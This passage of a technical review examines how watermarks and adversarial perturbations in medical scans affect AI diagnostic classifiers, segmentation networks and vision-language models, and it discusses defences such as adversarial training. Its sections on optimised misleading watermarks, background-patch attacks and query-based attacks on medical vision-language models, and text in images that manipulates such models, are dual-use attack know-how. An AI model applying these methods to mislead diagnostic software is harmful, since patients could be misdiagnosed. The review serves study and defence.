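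However, accuracy shows only the net change. In a test set of 2,000 images, a loss of 0.15 percentage points means three more errors. That could happen if three correct answers became wrong, or if eight became wrong and five wrong answers became correct.

*Bio-Inspired Watermarking Method for Authentication of Fundus Images* (Moya-Albor, Gomez-Coronel and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies from 2017 with similar findings for retinal photographs. Singh and Dutta reported that their watermark did not affect automated diagnosis of retinal disease. Dey and colleagues found a difference of 0.25% in the accuracy of software that traces blood vessels.

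Moya-Albor and colleagues hid a watermark along the blood vessels in 1,748 retinal photographs, with an average PSNR of about 54 dB, and tested four networks that grade diabetic eye disease on the watermarked images. They report that the grades stayed the same. Their evidence is mostly example images and the networks' confidence in each grade. That confidence changed by 0.002% on average for ResNet50 and by about 2% on some images for InceptionV3.

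Two of the four networks were poor tests of the watermark. VGG16 stopped improving after two passes through the training images, at an accuracy of 58.31%, which can happen when a network gives every image the most common grade. Such a network would give the same answer with or without a mark. ResNet50 reached 100%, which suggests that its training data included the test images. Its average confidence was 99.2%, so a faint mark had little chance of changing a grade.

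### Outlines of tumours and lung nodules

A classifier gives one answer for a whole image, while a segmentation network outlines a structure, such as a tumour, by deciding whether each pixel belongs to it. Zedan and colleagues, four of whom had worked on the 2024 study, expected segmentation to be more sensitive to watermarking because a mark might shift an outline without changing the diagnosis.

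The researchers used 4,793 brain MRI images with outlined tumours from the BRISC collection and 14,131 lung CT images with outlined nodules from the LIDC-IDRI collection. They trained six networks on 80% of each collection and kept 20% for testing. Five networks were established designs, and the sixth, AGFR-Net, was their own and uses attention to give more weight to informative features. They trained each network five times from different random starting points, then tested it on unmarked images and on copies with the LSB, additive wavelet and DWT-SVD watermarks described earlier.

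Their main measure was intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels that both the network and the experts marked divided by the number that either marked. If each marks 100 pixels and they share 90, the IoU is 90/110, or 0.82. If the network then misses one of the shared pixels, the IoU falls to 89/110, a relative loss of 1.1%.

The table gives the mean IoU on unmarked images and the percentage of that score lost with each watermark. The last column is for the strongest wavelet mark tested.

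| Scans | Network | Unmarked IoU | LSB, 60–62 dB | DWT-SVD, 50–51 dB | Wavelet, 47–49 dB | Strongest wavelet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | U-Net | 0.874 | 0.22% | 0.09% | 0.26% | 0.62% |
| Brain MRI | ResUNet++ | 0.870 | 0.24% | 0.09% | 0.33% | 0.79% |
| Brain MRI | SegNet | 0.856 | 0.13% | 0.15% | 0.21% | 0.41% |
| Brain MRI | FCDenseNet | 0.835 | 0.05% | 0.04% | 0.36% | 1.50% |
| Brain MRI | TernausNet | 0.865 | 0.07% | 0.03% | 0.24% | 0.42% |
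| Brain MRI | AGFR-Net | 0.889 | 0.37% | 0.15% | 0.44% | 0.63% |
| Lung CT | U-Net | 0.879 | 0.48% | 0.28% | 0.69% | 1.00% |
| Lung CT | ResUNet++ | 0.884 | 0.28% | 0.26% | 0.53% | 0.72% |
| Lung CT | SegNet | 0.869 | 0.90% | 0.66% | 0.98% | 1.43% |
| Lung CT | FCDenseNet | 0.872 | 0.76% | 0.18% | 0.87% | 1.24% |
| Lung CT | TernausNet | 0.875 | 0.09% | 0.08% | 0.31% | 0.58% |
| Lung CT | AGFR-Net | 0.908 | 0.22% | 0.19% | 0.29% | 0.54% |

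In their abstract, Zedan and colleagues report losses only for AGFR-Net, which were 0.15% to 0.44% on brain scans and 0.19% to 0.29% on lung scans. Other networks lost up to 0.98% on the lung scans. On the example nodule of 100 pixels, each of these losses would amount to less than one pixel.

The position of the outlines changed somewhat more than the overlap. With the wavelet mark, the distance between the two outlines (ignoring the most distant 5% of boundary points) grew by 4.3% for FCDenseNet on brain scans and by 3.3% for AGFR-Net on lung scans. It shrank slightly in three of the lung comparisons with other marks.

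Zedan and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Denisova, who tested a three-dimensional network on watermarked brain MRI scans. According to their summary, the marks distorted the scans but had a minimal effect on automated diagnosis.

### Whether the small losses are real

The researchers call the losses of accuracy statistically insignificant because every p-value from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test was above 0.05. This test ranks the differences between paired results and calculates how often chance would favour one side so strongly. If the pairs were the five training runs, the test could not have given a significant result, because the exact two-sided p-value is 2/2⁵ = 0.0625 even when all five runs get worse.

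It is unclear what the pairs were. An exact test on five pairs can produce p-values such as 0.0625, 0.125 and 0.1875, but not the published 0.082 or 0.120. The researchers may have used an approximation or compared individual images.

The results suggest a real but small effect. IoU fell in all 36 comparisons at the standard strengths. On lung scans with the wavelet mark, SegNet's IoU fell by 0.0085, about three times the standard deviation between its training runs. The comparisons are not independent, because the networks shared test images, but random variation between runs alone would probably have produced at least a few gains.

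The IoU figures may understate the loss for the tumours and nodules. Zedan and colleagues also report the Dice score, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two outlines' sizes. In the 100-pixel example it is 180/200, or 0.90. For any single outline, Dice is at least as high as IoU, yet the published Dice scores are lower than the IoU scores for every network. Averaging the tumour's IoU with the background's, which is nearly always close to 1, would explain this. U-Net's Dice score of 0.859 on unmarked brain scans corresponds to a tumour IoU of about 0.753, and averaging that with a background IoU of 0.995 gives the reported 0.874.

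If the researchers averaged this way, the percentage loss for the tumour alone was more than twice the loss in the table. The Dice scores do not have this problem, and at the standard strengths they fell by at most 1.5%, for FCDenseNet on lung scans.

### How much of each mark reached the networks

The networks received images reduced from 256 by 256 pixels to 128 by 128. The DWT-SVD scheme embeds its mark at 1,024 by 1,024, in fine detail that shrinking an image can erase. This mark caused the smallest losses of accuracy, but little of it may have been left in the images the networks received.

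The LSB mark was about ten decibels fainter than the DWT-SVD mark but did more harm in 11 of 12 comparisons. This may be because the LSB mark probably went through only one halving. Hiding 4,096 bits changes about 2,048 pixels, which gives a PSNR of 63 dB in a 256 by 256 image and 75 dB in a 1,024 by 1,024 image, and the reported PSNR of 60 to 62 dB is close to that of the smaller image. The LSB mark also follows strong edges, and a segmentation network often has to place its outline along an edge.

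The additive wavelet mark may have missed most of the tumours. Its 64 by 64 logo fits into the coarse sub-band LL4 only if the image is at least 1,024 pixels wide. If the software put one copy of the logo in each detail sub-band of a colour image of that size, changing only the blue channel on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, the PSNR would be about 47 dB, which agrees with the reported 47 to 49 dB. But the three detail copies would all fall in the same patch of 128 by 128 pixels, less than 2% of the scan. If the software wrote them at the start of each sub-band, that patch would be in a corner, where a brain scan is usually black.

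The copy in LL4 covers the whole scan, but at the standard strength it is too faint to survive rounding to 8 bits. Much of the measured loss could therefore come from converting and resizing the marked images, if the unmarked test images did not go through the same steps. Zedan and colleagues report no control in which they ran the embedding software without adding a mark.

The tests at higher strength are more informative. The researchers raised α for LL4 from 0.001 to 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and α for the detail sub-bands from 0.1 to 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5. If these values use the same scale as before, about half of the scan's 16 by 16 blocks are 24 grey levels brighter in the blue channel of the strongest LL4 copy. This alone would reduce the PSNR to about 28 dB, and blocks of that size are still present after the reduction to 128 by 128 pixels. IoU still fell by no more than 1.5%.

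That result would be strong evidence that segmentation tolerates a coarse, visible pattern if the networks received the colour images. If the software converted the scans to greyscale first, the 24 levels would shrink to about three. Zedan and colleagues do not state whether the scans were converted, and they give PSNR values only for the standard strength.

### Networks trained on watermarked images

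In all of these experiments, the researchers added watermarks after training. Marks in the training images raise another problem, because the network can learn from them.

*Poster* (2019) reports an early test of visible watermarks on the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell for all three networks, more so when the marks were more opaque. Networks with more parameters lost less accuracy. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration of the Influence on Training Deep Learning Models*, also studied training on watermarked image collections. Zedan and colleagues list it among studies in which performance declined by an amount that depended on how much the mark distorted the images.

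Xing, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Efficacy of Invisible Watermarks in AI-Generated Medical Images*, tested invisible watermarks on artificial chest X-rays. Hospitals and researchers can add such images to a training set when real scans are scarce, and a watermark would identify them as artificial. The researchers generated the X-rays with two kinds of model and embedded the word "synthetic" in each one, using a wavelet transform and a cosine transform. They then trained classifiers on both real and artificial X-rays to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs).

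On real X-rays of the same kind, classifiers trained with marked images did about as well as those trained with unmarked ones. But when the researchers reused the features that the networks had learned for a different task, recognising pneumonia in children, accuracy dropped significantly for networks trained with marked images. Standard measures of image quality did not predict this drop, since they were almost identical before and after watermarking.

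Xing and colleagues suggest that changing the images' frequencies kept the networks from learning features that apply more broadly, but they did not test this. Another possible explanation is the make-up of the training set. About 75% of the real training scans showed fluid, compared with half of the artificial ones, so marked images were less likely to show it than unmarked ones. A network could have used the watermark as a clue to the diagnosis, much as Eichelberg and colleagues had feared in 2020. It could also have recognised the artificial images by other signs, so this difference alone does not prove that the watermark was responsible.

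Neither the 2022 experiment nor the studies that found almost no loss of accuracy involve this kind of learning. They reached different results on how a watermark affects a network trained on clean images.

### Why the results differ from those of 2022

The table compares the studies that tested networks trained on clean images. Classification losses are in accuracy, and segmentation losses are in mean IoU. The PSNR values for 2022 are the earlier estimates for scans of 224 by 224 pixels.

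| Study and mark | PSNR | Task | Searched for a harmful position | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammed and colleagues | 66–68 dB | Classification | No | 0.15% |
| Moya-Albor and colleagues | 54 dB | Classification | No | No change of grade reported |
| Zedan and colleagues, standard strengths | 47–62 dB | Segmentation | No | 0.98% |
| Apostolidis and Papakostas, faintest mark, X-ray and MRI | About 52 dB | Classification | 81 positions | 2.0 points |
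| Apostolidis and Papakostas, faintest mark, CT | About 52 dB | Classification | 81 positions | 12.2 points |
| Apostolidis and Papakostas, strongest mark, all scans | About 26 dB | Classification | 81 positions | 40.6 points |

The 2024 result does not conflict with the 2022 results for the strongest marks. Those marks have an estimated squared change more than 10,000 times that of the marks Mohammed and colleagues used, so a classifier can easily fail on them and still be accurate on images with the weaker marks.

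The effect of the faintest marks of 2022 is harder to explain by their size. These Krawtchouk marks lowered classifiers' accuracy on CT scans by 6 to 12 percentage points, while the wavelet marks of 2026 lowered segmentation networks' IoU by less than 1%. At an estimated 52 dB, the 2022 marks changed the scans less than the DWT-SVD and wavelet marks of 2026 did. If the true figure was about 46 dB, as the 2016 measurements suggest it might be, the 2022 marks changed the scans more, but the two sets of marks would still be close in energy.

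The results differ much less on X-rays and MRI scans, where the faintest watermarks tested in 2022 lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 2.0 points. These are losses at the worst of 81 positions, and searching for the worst position could account for some of them. Each X-ray counted for about 0.3 points of accuracy, so an average loss as small as 0.15% would have been too small to detect. Choosing positions without reference to the classifier could well have brought these results close to those of the later studies.

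The search cannot explain the much larger losses on CT scans. A more likely cause is the collection itself, or some processing that only the marked scans went through. The 2026 lung scans came from a different collection and showed no comparable drop. With the wavelet mark, five of the six networks lost more on lung CT than on brain MRI, but by less than one percentage point. Lung nodules can be very small, so each misplaced pixel lowers the score more.

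Zedan and colleagues divided their collections by image, so slices from one patient may have been in both the training and test sets, as was probably the case in 2022. Recognising a patient can reveal whether that person has COVID-19, but it helps less with segmentation, because the network still has to find the edge of the nodule in each slice.

Resizing also makes comparing the watermarks by PSNR unreliable, because it weakens first-level wavelet detail more than the broader Krawtchouk ripples. This may explain part of the difference between the two studies, but it would not explain why the faintest Krawtchouk marks did so much more harm on CT scans than on X-rays or MRI.

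Segmentation and classification also respond differently to a watermark. In segmentation, a slight change in the network's scores relabels only the pixels close to a decision boundary, so the outline moves a little. In classification, the same small change has no effect on most scans but reverses the diagnosis on a few. MobileNetV2 lost 12.2 points of accuracy on CT scans, which meant about 29 more wrong diagnoses among 240 images. A fall of half a percent in average IoU can't be converted into a number of wrong diagnoses, and it could include a few scans in which the network missed the nodule entirely.

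For this reason, the 2026 results are weak evidence about whether a classifier would keep its accuracy with marks of 47 to 51 dB. The 2024 study tested classifiers, but its marks had a squared change about one-thirtieth that of the faintest 2022 marks. Only the retinal study tested classifiers on ordinary marks roughly as strong as those faintest 2022 marks, and two of its four networks were unlikely to change their outputs with any mark.

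## Watermarks computed to mislead a classifier

An ordinary watermark can change a classifier's answer only if its pattern happens to overlap the features the classifier uses. An algorithm can create this overlap deliberately by adjusting the watermark, checking the classifier's response, and repeating until the answer changes. Researchers developed the main methods on everyday photographs before applying them to medical images.

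### One objective with three terms

Let x be the original image, x_w the marked image, m the message, and m̂ the message that the reading software recovers. The designer of a computed watermark looks for the marked image that makes this sum as small as possible:

a · D(x, x_w) + b · E(m, m̂) − c · J(θ, x_w, y)

D is the difference between the two images, E counts errors in the recovered message, and J is the classifier's loss for the correct answer y. Because J is subtracted, raising the classifier's loss lowers the sum. The weights a, b and c set the importance of each goal.

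An ordinary watermark has c = 0, because its designer ignores the classifier. PGD noise has b = 0, because it carries no message. PGD also replaces the first term with a fixed limit ε.

All three terms can be kept because many different marked images carry the same message. In the earlier dither modulation example, the embedder stored a 0 by moving a moment from 437 to 420. Moving it to 520 would also store a 0, since both values are on the grid for that bit. An embedder could choose whichever value misleads the classifier more, but moving to 520 changes the moment by 83 instead of 17, which makes the mark more visible.

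The goals can also conflict. *Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation* (2025) describes a scheme that puts an authorisation mark and a protective perturbation in one image. The two can interfere when they alter the same pixels, so the scheme gives each its own set of frequency coefficients.

### Hiding one photograph in another

*Generating Image Adversarial Examples by Embedding Digital Watermarks* uses a second photograph as the watermark. Xiang and colleagues combined a wavelet transform with patchwork, an older technique that brightens some parts of an image and darkens others so that the overall brightness hardly changes. They split each colour channel of the first photograph into three levels of wavelet coefficients. They then add a faint copy of the second photograph's coarse content to the coarse coefficients and subtract the same copy from the three detail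 sub-bands at the third level. The strength is 0.04 for green, 0.02 for red and 0.01 for blue.

The researchers attacked eight convolutional networks using the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10. For each photograph, the software drew 100 random pictures from the same collection and embedded them one at a time, up to twice each, until the network's classification changed. The attack succeeded on 95.47% of photographs on average, ranging from 89.77% with VGG19 to 98.71% with EfficientNetB0, and on 66.66% with a vision transformer.

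Trying many pictures can make a success likely even if each one rarely works. If each picture had only a 3% chance of changing the classifier's answer, at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed 95% of the time. Xiang and colleagues do not report how often a single picture worked, so their result does not show that a typical mark of this kind is dangerous.

They also ran a baseline that used white images with Gaussian noise as the embedded pictures, and reported an average success rate of 88.82%. That figure is probably slightly too low, because the total for one network, DenseNet121, is given as 80.79% although its results for the ten classes average 90.2%. Correcting this raises the overall average to 90.0%. Noise therefore worked nearly as well as photographs. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the picture's content, because a white image is brighter than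 most photographs and leaves a stronger mark.

The fixed strength controls the objective's first term, and repeated trials raise the classifier's error. The message term is missing because the researchers did not test whether anyone could recover the hidden photograph. The method is closer to a searched watermark than to a fully optimised one because it relies on random trials.

### Choosing the place and opacity of a logo

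Jia, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Adv-watermark*, used a visible logo, whose message people read directly. Inside the logo's outline, each pixel becomes a mixture of the logo w and the original image:

x_w = t · w + (1 − t) · x

The opacity t could range from 0.39 to 0.78. An algorithm searched for the opacity and position that gave the correct class the lowest probability. It started from several random candidates, moved each one at random, improved it locally, and mixed the result with the previous version. It then kept whichever version lowered the probability more. The search needed the network's class probabilities but not its gradients.

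In tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and five networks, university logos changed the predicted class 97% of the time at the largest size (4/9 of the photograph) and 69% at the smallest (1/16). A half-opaque logo over nearly half of a photograph may hide the object, so the results for small logos are better evidence that position matters.

To compare positions directly, the researchers put the same logos in ordinary positions on 30 photographs and traced the disturbance through the layers of VGG16. They concluded that the logos could fool the network in the chosen positions but not in ordinary ones.

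Jia and colleagues also tested photographs of faces, allowing the logo only in the areas beside the face. The MIT logo still caused errors in 62% of photographs when it was a quarter of the picture's size and in 54% when it was an eighth. This matters to hospitals that keep watermarks away from the region of interest, because such a mark can still cause errors if someone chose its position to mislead the classifier.

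### A universal perturbation that carries a secret

Zhang and colleagues trained the hiding network described earlier to minimise a single loss function, the size of its pattern plus 0.75 times the error in the recovered secret minus 0.001 times the target classifier's loss. No pixel could change by more than 10/255, or ten grey levels, so the PSNR was at least 28.1 dB.

The table compares this pattern with a universal perturbation that has the same limit but carries no secret. The last column is the average error per pixel in the recovered picture, in grey levels.

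| Network | Answers changed, no secret | Answers changed, with secret | Error in recovered secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.4% | 93.8% | 13.6 |
| GoogleNet | 86.0% | 85.0% | 8.9 |
| VGG16 | 92.6% | 92.7% | 14.2 |
| VGG19 | 94.4% | 95.8% | 11.1 |
| ResNet152 | 86.7% | 90.3% | 11.9 |

Carrying a secret hardly weakened the attack, and on ResNet152 the pattern with a secret changed more predictions than the pattern without one. However, the attack made the recovered picture less accurate. Its average error was about 3.5 grey levels without the attack term and roughly three to four times as large with it. The secret picture was still recognisable, but a message of exact bits might need error correction to survive a similar loss of quality.

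### When the wrong answer is the message

*Adversarial Embedding* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2019) uses adversarial attacks to hide a message in a series of images. The sender uses a targeted attack to make a network put each image in a chosen class, and the sequence of classes encodes the message. With ten classes, each image carries one decimal digit, or about 3.3 bits, so a 52-bit message takes 16 images. The receiver decodes the message by running the same network on the images. The network can serve as the secret key because targeted perturbations made on one network rarely produce the same wrong class on another.

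*Adversarial Shallow Watermarking* (2025) uses the methods of adversarial attacks for ordinary watermarking, without attacking a classifier. It adjusts the image until a fixed, randomly generated decoder outputs the right message, so the objective has no term for causing diagnostic or other errors.

Other systems train an embedder to add a watermark that can be read back and also misleads a classifier. *Are Watermarks Bugs for Deepfake Detectors?* (2024) first trains an embedder and a reader to produce a robust watermark, then adjusts both networks so that the marked images also fool a substitute deepfake detector. *DIP-Watermark* (2024) similarly combines a readable identity mark with an attack on face recognition.

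In *Adversarial Watermarking for Face Recognition* (2024), the attacker leaves the embedding network unchanged. The attacker adds a small perturbation to a photograph and chooses the message to embed, and the perturbation and watermark together mislead the face recognition model. The embedding software may therefore be ordinary, even though the combined change to the image is computed to mislead. In a hospital, an equivalent attacker would need some control over both the scan and the text that the software embeds.

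### How MIAD-MARK protects medical images

The protective use of adversarial perturbations is now a research field of its own, surveyed in *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026). The main medical example is MIAD-MARK, from *Preventing Unauthorized AI Over-Analysis by Medical Image Adversarial Watermarking*. Wei, Pu and colleagues were concerned that online services might analyse patients' scans without permission and use the results to sell those patients ineffective or counterfeit medicines. Their visible logo misleads the analysis software and identifies the image's owner. MIAD-MARK blends the logo into the image in the same way as Adv-watermark, which Wei had also worked on.

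The software first uses PGD to compute a faint perturbation δ, meant to disrupt tools that remove logos, and lets no pixel change by more than 8/255. It then makes a heat map of the areas that most influenced a network's diagnosis and keeps the logo out of them. It also rotates the logo and shifts its colours, which leaves it recognisable.

An evolutionary algorithm then searches for a watermark position and opacity that make the network misclassify the image. It tries a sparse grid of positions, keeps the 15 candidates that most reduce confidence in the correct diagnosis, and varies and recombines them. The search stops when the network misclassifies the image or after two rounds. In tests with seven logos, it needed an average of 34 classifications per retinal photograph, 44 per skin image and 128 per MRI scan.

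The logo is fairly large. Wei and colleagues state that an example logo covers 7% of a 224-pixel image at their chosen setting, but their scaling formula gives about 14%.

### Results on known and unknown networks

Wei and colleagues used 1,200 retinal photographs with four grades of diabetic eye disease, 25,331 images of eight kinds of skin lesion, and 3,064 MRI slices showing three types of brain tumour. They trained six networks: ResNet50, VGG16, InceptionV3, MobileNetV3, DenseNet121 and a vision transformer. They watermarked only images that the networks had diagnosed correctly, so accuracy before watermarking was 100%.

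Average accuracy was 84.30% with logos of random position and opacity. When the algorithm chose both, accuracy fell to 38.62%, and rotating and recolouring the logo lowered it further to 31.82%. The lowest accuracy in a single result was 8.57%, on retinal photographs.

This is the clearest available comparison between a random mark and an optimised one of the same kind on medical images. The random logo caused a loss of about 16 points, and optimising it caused another 52. The 16 points probably overstate the net loss in practice, because the test excluded cases where a mark turns a wrong answer into a correct one.

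These results are for networks that the algorithm had queried during the search. To test the mark on an unknown network, the researchers ran the search on the combined confidence of five networks, then classified the marked images with the sixth. Average accuracy was 56.73% on the retinal photographs and 58.90% on the skin images. Unknown networks, which an unauthorised service would normally use, therefore still classified more than half of the marked images correctly.

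Faint random noise also undid some of the marks. In one experiment, the researchers added it to marked images that the network always misdiagnosed. The network then correctly diagnosed about 28% of the retinal photographs and 34% of the skin images, but fewer than 2% of the MRI scans. They therefore add δ before searching for the logo's position, so that the search accounts for its effect.

### Removing the logo with and without permission

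An authorised user receives a key for each image, containing the logo's position and opacity, any changes to its shape or colour, and δ. Inside the logo's outline, the software reverses the blending and then subtracts the perturbation:

x = (x_w − t · w) / (1 − t) − δ

In the researchers' test, accuracy was 0% on the marked images and returned to 100% after recovery, and SSIM matched that of the originals.

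Recovery is less exact than with a reversible watermark. The formula restores the exact pixels only if the marked image has not been rounded or compressed. At an opacity of 80%, it multiplies what is left of the original by five, so a rounding error of half a grey level grows to 2.5 levels. At full opacity, which the published algorithm allows, none of the original remains under the logo.

The key is also large, because δ has a value for every pixel. A hospital that can send this key securely could probably send the clean scan the same way. *Unauthorized AI cannot Recognize Me* (2018) avoids the separate key by hiding the perturbation reversibly inside the altered image. The software extracts the perturbation, undoes the changes made to hide it, and then subtracts the perturbation to restore the original exactly. *DP-TRAE* (2025) also uses reversible perturbations, which are meant to transfer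 between models.

To test removal without a key, Wei and colleagues trained two neural networks on medical images to find and erase logos. When the marked images lacked δ, the six diagnostic networks averaged about 62% accuracy on the cleaned images. With δ, the removal networks often misidentified healthy or diseased tissue as part of the logo and damaged it, and accuracy fell to about 39%. The published tests cover only these two removal networks, so they do not show how well δ works against other tools.

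High average PSNR did not guarantee a reliable diagnosis on the retinal photographs. After removal without δ, the cleaned images had a PSNR of about 44 dB against the originals, but accuracy was only 44% with one removal network and 49% with the other. The remaining errors were not designed to mislead a classifier, but they may have been concentrated where it was vulnerable. The removal networks may instead have smoothed away fine signs of disease, much as discarding high-order moments did in X-rays.

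*BlurGuard* (2025), a study of protection against AI image editing, notes a more basic limit, which is that the perturbation no longer protects an image once an unprotected copy becomes public. Hospitals keep clean originals and may share them with other clinics, and each copy increases the chance that an unmarked version will leak.

### What happens if a protected scan reaches a hospital's own software

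The mark can mislead a legitimate diagnostic system as well as an unauthorised service. If a transfer between clinics or a software fault separates a marked scan from its key, the hospital's diagnostic software may give a wrong answer with no warning. A radiologist would see the logo, but might not know that it can affect the software. Programs that sort scans by urgency pose a greater risk, because they could move a sick patient down the queue before anyone looks at the image.

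Encryption fails more safely than MIAD-MARK, because a recipient without the right key has no usable image and knows that something is wrong. A MIAD-MARK image looks usable, but the diagnosis may be false.

The heat map only partly protects the doctor's view. It shows the areas that influenced one network, which may differ from the areas a doctor needs to see. If the network relies on a shortcut, such as a printed letter, the software would keep the logo off the letter and might put it over the disease.

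Wei and colleagues present the scheme as a way to protect privacy, but its protection against unknown software is uncertain, and it creates a new risk for legitimate software. It is easiest to justify when no clinical decision depends on the marked copy, as with an illustration on a website.

*X-Mark* (2026) protects chest X-ray collections by embedding nearly invisible, computed marks that let an owner later test whether someone trained a model on the images without permission. Training on the marked images teaches the model a hidden response that the owner can check. Unlike MIAD-MARK, the method puts its changes in the areas that matter most to a network. It also suppresses very fine texture so that the marks survive when software shrinks the large X-rays.

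### PGD noise under the name of a watermark

Sadik and colleagues' "adversarial watermark" is PGD noise, so its objective has no term for embedding a message. They trained three networks to recognise atopic dermatitis, eczema, herpes, moles and melanoma, and measured accuracy before and after adding the noise.

| Network | Clean images | Images with PGD noise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 94.4% | 27.6% | 66.8 points |
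| ResNet-50 | 94.2% | 70.0% | 24.2 points |
| VGG16 | 84.0% | 54.4% | 29.6 points |

Sadik and colleagues conclude that the transformer is much more vulnerable, and attribute this to the way it weighs every part of the image against every other. But they do not give ε, so readers cannot compare the strength of the noise with that of other attacks. They also do not make clear which network they used to make the noise. They set out to study how perturbations made for transformers transfer to convolutional networks, so they may have used the transformer. If so, ResNet-50 and VGG16 faced a weaker attack than the transformer did.

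Earlier results support that reading. When Ma and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 directly with PGD on images of skin lesions, a change of one grey level per pixel reduced its accuracy to 0.4%. An accuracy of 70.0% after a direct attack would be surprisingly high, unless the noise was extremely faint or the attack stopped after very few steps.

Wei and colleagues found that their transformer resisted the logos better than most of the convolutional networks, and they attributed this to its global view of the image. Sadik and colleagues blame the same property for the transformer's weakness. Both explanations could be partly right, since a logo disturbs one area and PGD noise covers the whole image. But the two teams used different images and attacks, and neither isolated the effect of global attention.

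### Vision-language models

Recent work has moved from classifiers to vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. Their errors can be harder to notice because a wrong diagnosis may come with a fluent explanation.

*When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest parallel to a watermark outside the region of interest, although its perturbation carries no message for software to recover. The method separates the diagnostic area of a scan from the background and changes only patches of the background. An algorithm adjusts these patches until substitute models describe them much as they would an image containing a false diagnosis. Another term in the objective draws a model's attention away from the diagnostic area and towards the patches.

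The researchers computed the changes using four substitute models and tested them on six others, with 1,000 images that included X-rays, CT and MRI scans, ultrasound and skin photographs. Another language model graded how far each answer shifted toward a plausible but wrong diagnosis. The average grade was 0.79 for InternVL and 0.75 for Qwen2.5-VL, two general-purpose open models, and 0.46 to 0.48 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without the attention term, the grade for Gemini fell to 0.27.

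These grades do not measure the share of patients misdiagnosed. The main comparison also has no row for unaltered scans, so it is unclear how much of each grade reflects mistakes the models would have made anyway. In a smaller test that is easier to interpret, the attack made BioMedLlama-Vision, a medical model, choose the wrong class more than 90% of the time on 100 chest X-rays.

Ghosh and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible, but each background pixel could shift by up to 16 grey levels, which may be noticeable on plain black. Three medical interns rated the images' preserved quality at 3.5 on average, compared with 3.1 and 1.5 for two rival attacks, but these ratings don't show that the changes were invisible. With a limit of four grey levels, the grade fell from 0.74 to 0.43 for Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.48 to 0.33 for Gemini. The researchers expect the attack to have less effect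 on tissue slides, which have little background to alter.

Other attacks change the whole image. *SPARTA* (Hanif, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) computes perturbations in the frequency domain that are meant to work whatever question the user asks. Across three medical models and four sets of questions, these perturbations succeeded 67% of the time on average, compared with 62% for the baseline attack.

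*Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* reports an attack that needs only the scores a model gives to its possible next words. On multiple-choice medical questions, it changed over 40% of the initially correct answers given by two versions of MedGemma, a medical model, and by the general-purpose Qwen3-VL. The attack worked better when it could alter colours rather than only brightness, because three colour channels offer more ways to change the answer. Wei and colleagues likewise found greyscale MRI scans harder to attack than colour photographs, and suggested the lack of colour as one reason.

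For comparison, *VSF-Med* (2025), a framework for testing medical vision-language models, includes an ordinary message hidden in the least significant bit of every pixel. *VSF-Med* describes this change as extremely subtle and cautions that it may not affect a model's output, as the linear estimate would predict for a pattern unrelated to the gradient.

Many vision-language models can read text in an image, so visible text creates a problem for them that ordinary classifiers rarely have. In *OCR-Mediated Modality Dominance in Vision-Language Models*, Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) studied ten such models on 600 brain MRI examinations, some with text embedded in the image. They warn that an attacker can use this text to manipulate a model unless the system treats it as untrusted. A visible watermark could therefore mislead a model through the meaning of its words, even if its pattern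 and position were chosen without using the model's gradient.

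## Defences in the classifier and its input

A hospital can't always control which marks are added to a scan before it arrives, but it can retrain the classifier, clean the scan, screen it for hidden changes, or classify many noisy copies of it and take the majority result. Researchers developed all four defences mainly against computed perturbations and have rarely tested them on watermarks.

### Adversarial training

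Ordinary training reduces the loss on clean images. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues used in 2017, reduces the loss on the most harmful perturbed version of each image:

min_θ E[ max_δ J(θ, x + δ, y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here E is the average over the training images. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which the training software usually solves approximately with a few steps of PGD. The software then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. It has to compute new perturbations as training goes on, because the old ones were fitted to weights that have since changed.

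Sadik and colleagues applied adversarial training to the three networks that they had attacked with PGD noise.

| Network | Clean images, before retraining | PGD noise, before retraining | PGD noise, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 94.4% | 27.6% | 90.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.2% | 70.0% | 81.6% |
| VGG16 | 84.0% | 54.4% | 82.6% |

They conclude that the defence is highly effective for the transformer, but they do not state whether they ran PGD again on the retrained networks, and the conclusion depends on this. They write that the method generalises well to "previously misclassified perturbations", which suggests they may have reused the old noise. If so, the 90.0% shows only that the new transformer resists noise made for the old one. An attacker with access to the retrained network would compute new noise, and accuracy could be much lower.

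Sadik and colleagues also give no accuracy on clean images after retraining, so it is unclear whether the defence makes the classifier less accurate for ordinary patients. They noticed that the transformer's training loss fell very quickly and warned that the model might overfit to the adversarial patterns.

Adversarial training does not always lower accuracy on clean images. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, compared two versions of EfficientNet, a convolutional network, on everyday photographs. The adversarially trained version was more accurate on clean photographs, at 84.3% against 82.8%. It also had some protection when they attacked each version directly. PGD succeeded on 71.8% of photographs with the adversarially trained version, compared with 88.0% with the other, and needed larger perturbations to succeed.

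The results on X-rays are weaker. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, tested four attacks on networks that detect several diseases at once. Three were FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, which searches for a very small perturbation that changes the network's output. The fourth rebuilds the X-ray with an image generator and adjusts the generator's text input until the classifier fails. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The first row matches their results for EfficientNet, which scored 0.799 on clean X-rays.

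| Defence | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Image generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.523 | 0.496 | 0.508 | 0.444 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.536 | 0.512 | 0.512 | 0.458 |
| JPEG compression | 0.525 | 0.533 | 0.525 | 0.465 |
| Adversarial training, 50% adversarial images | 0.568 | 0.577 | 0.575 | 0.494 |
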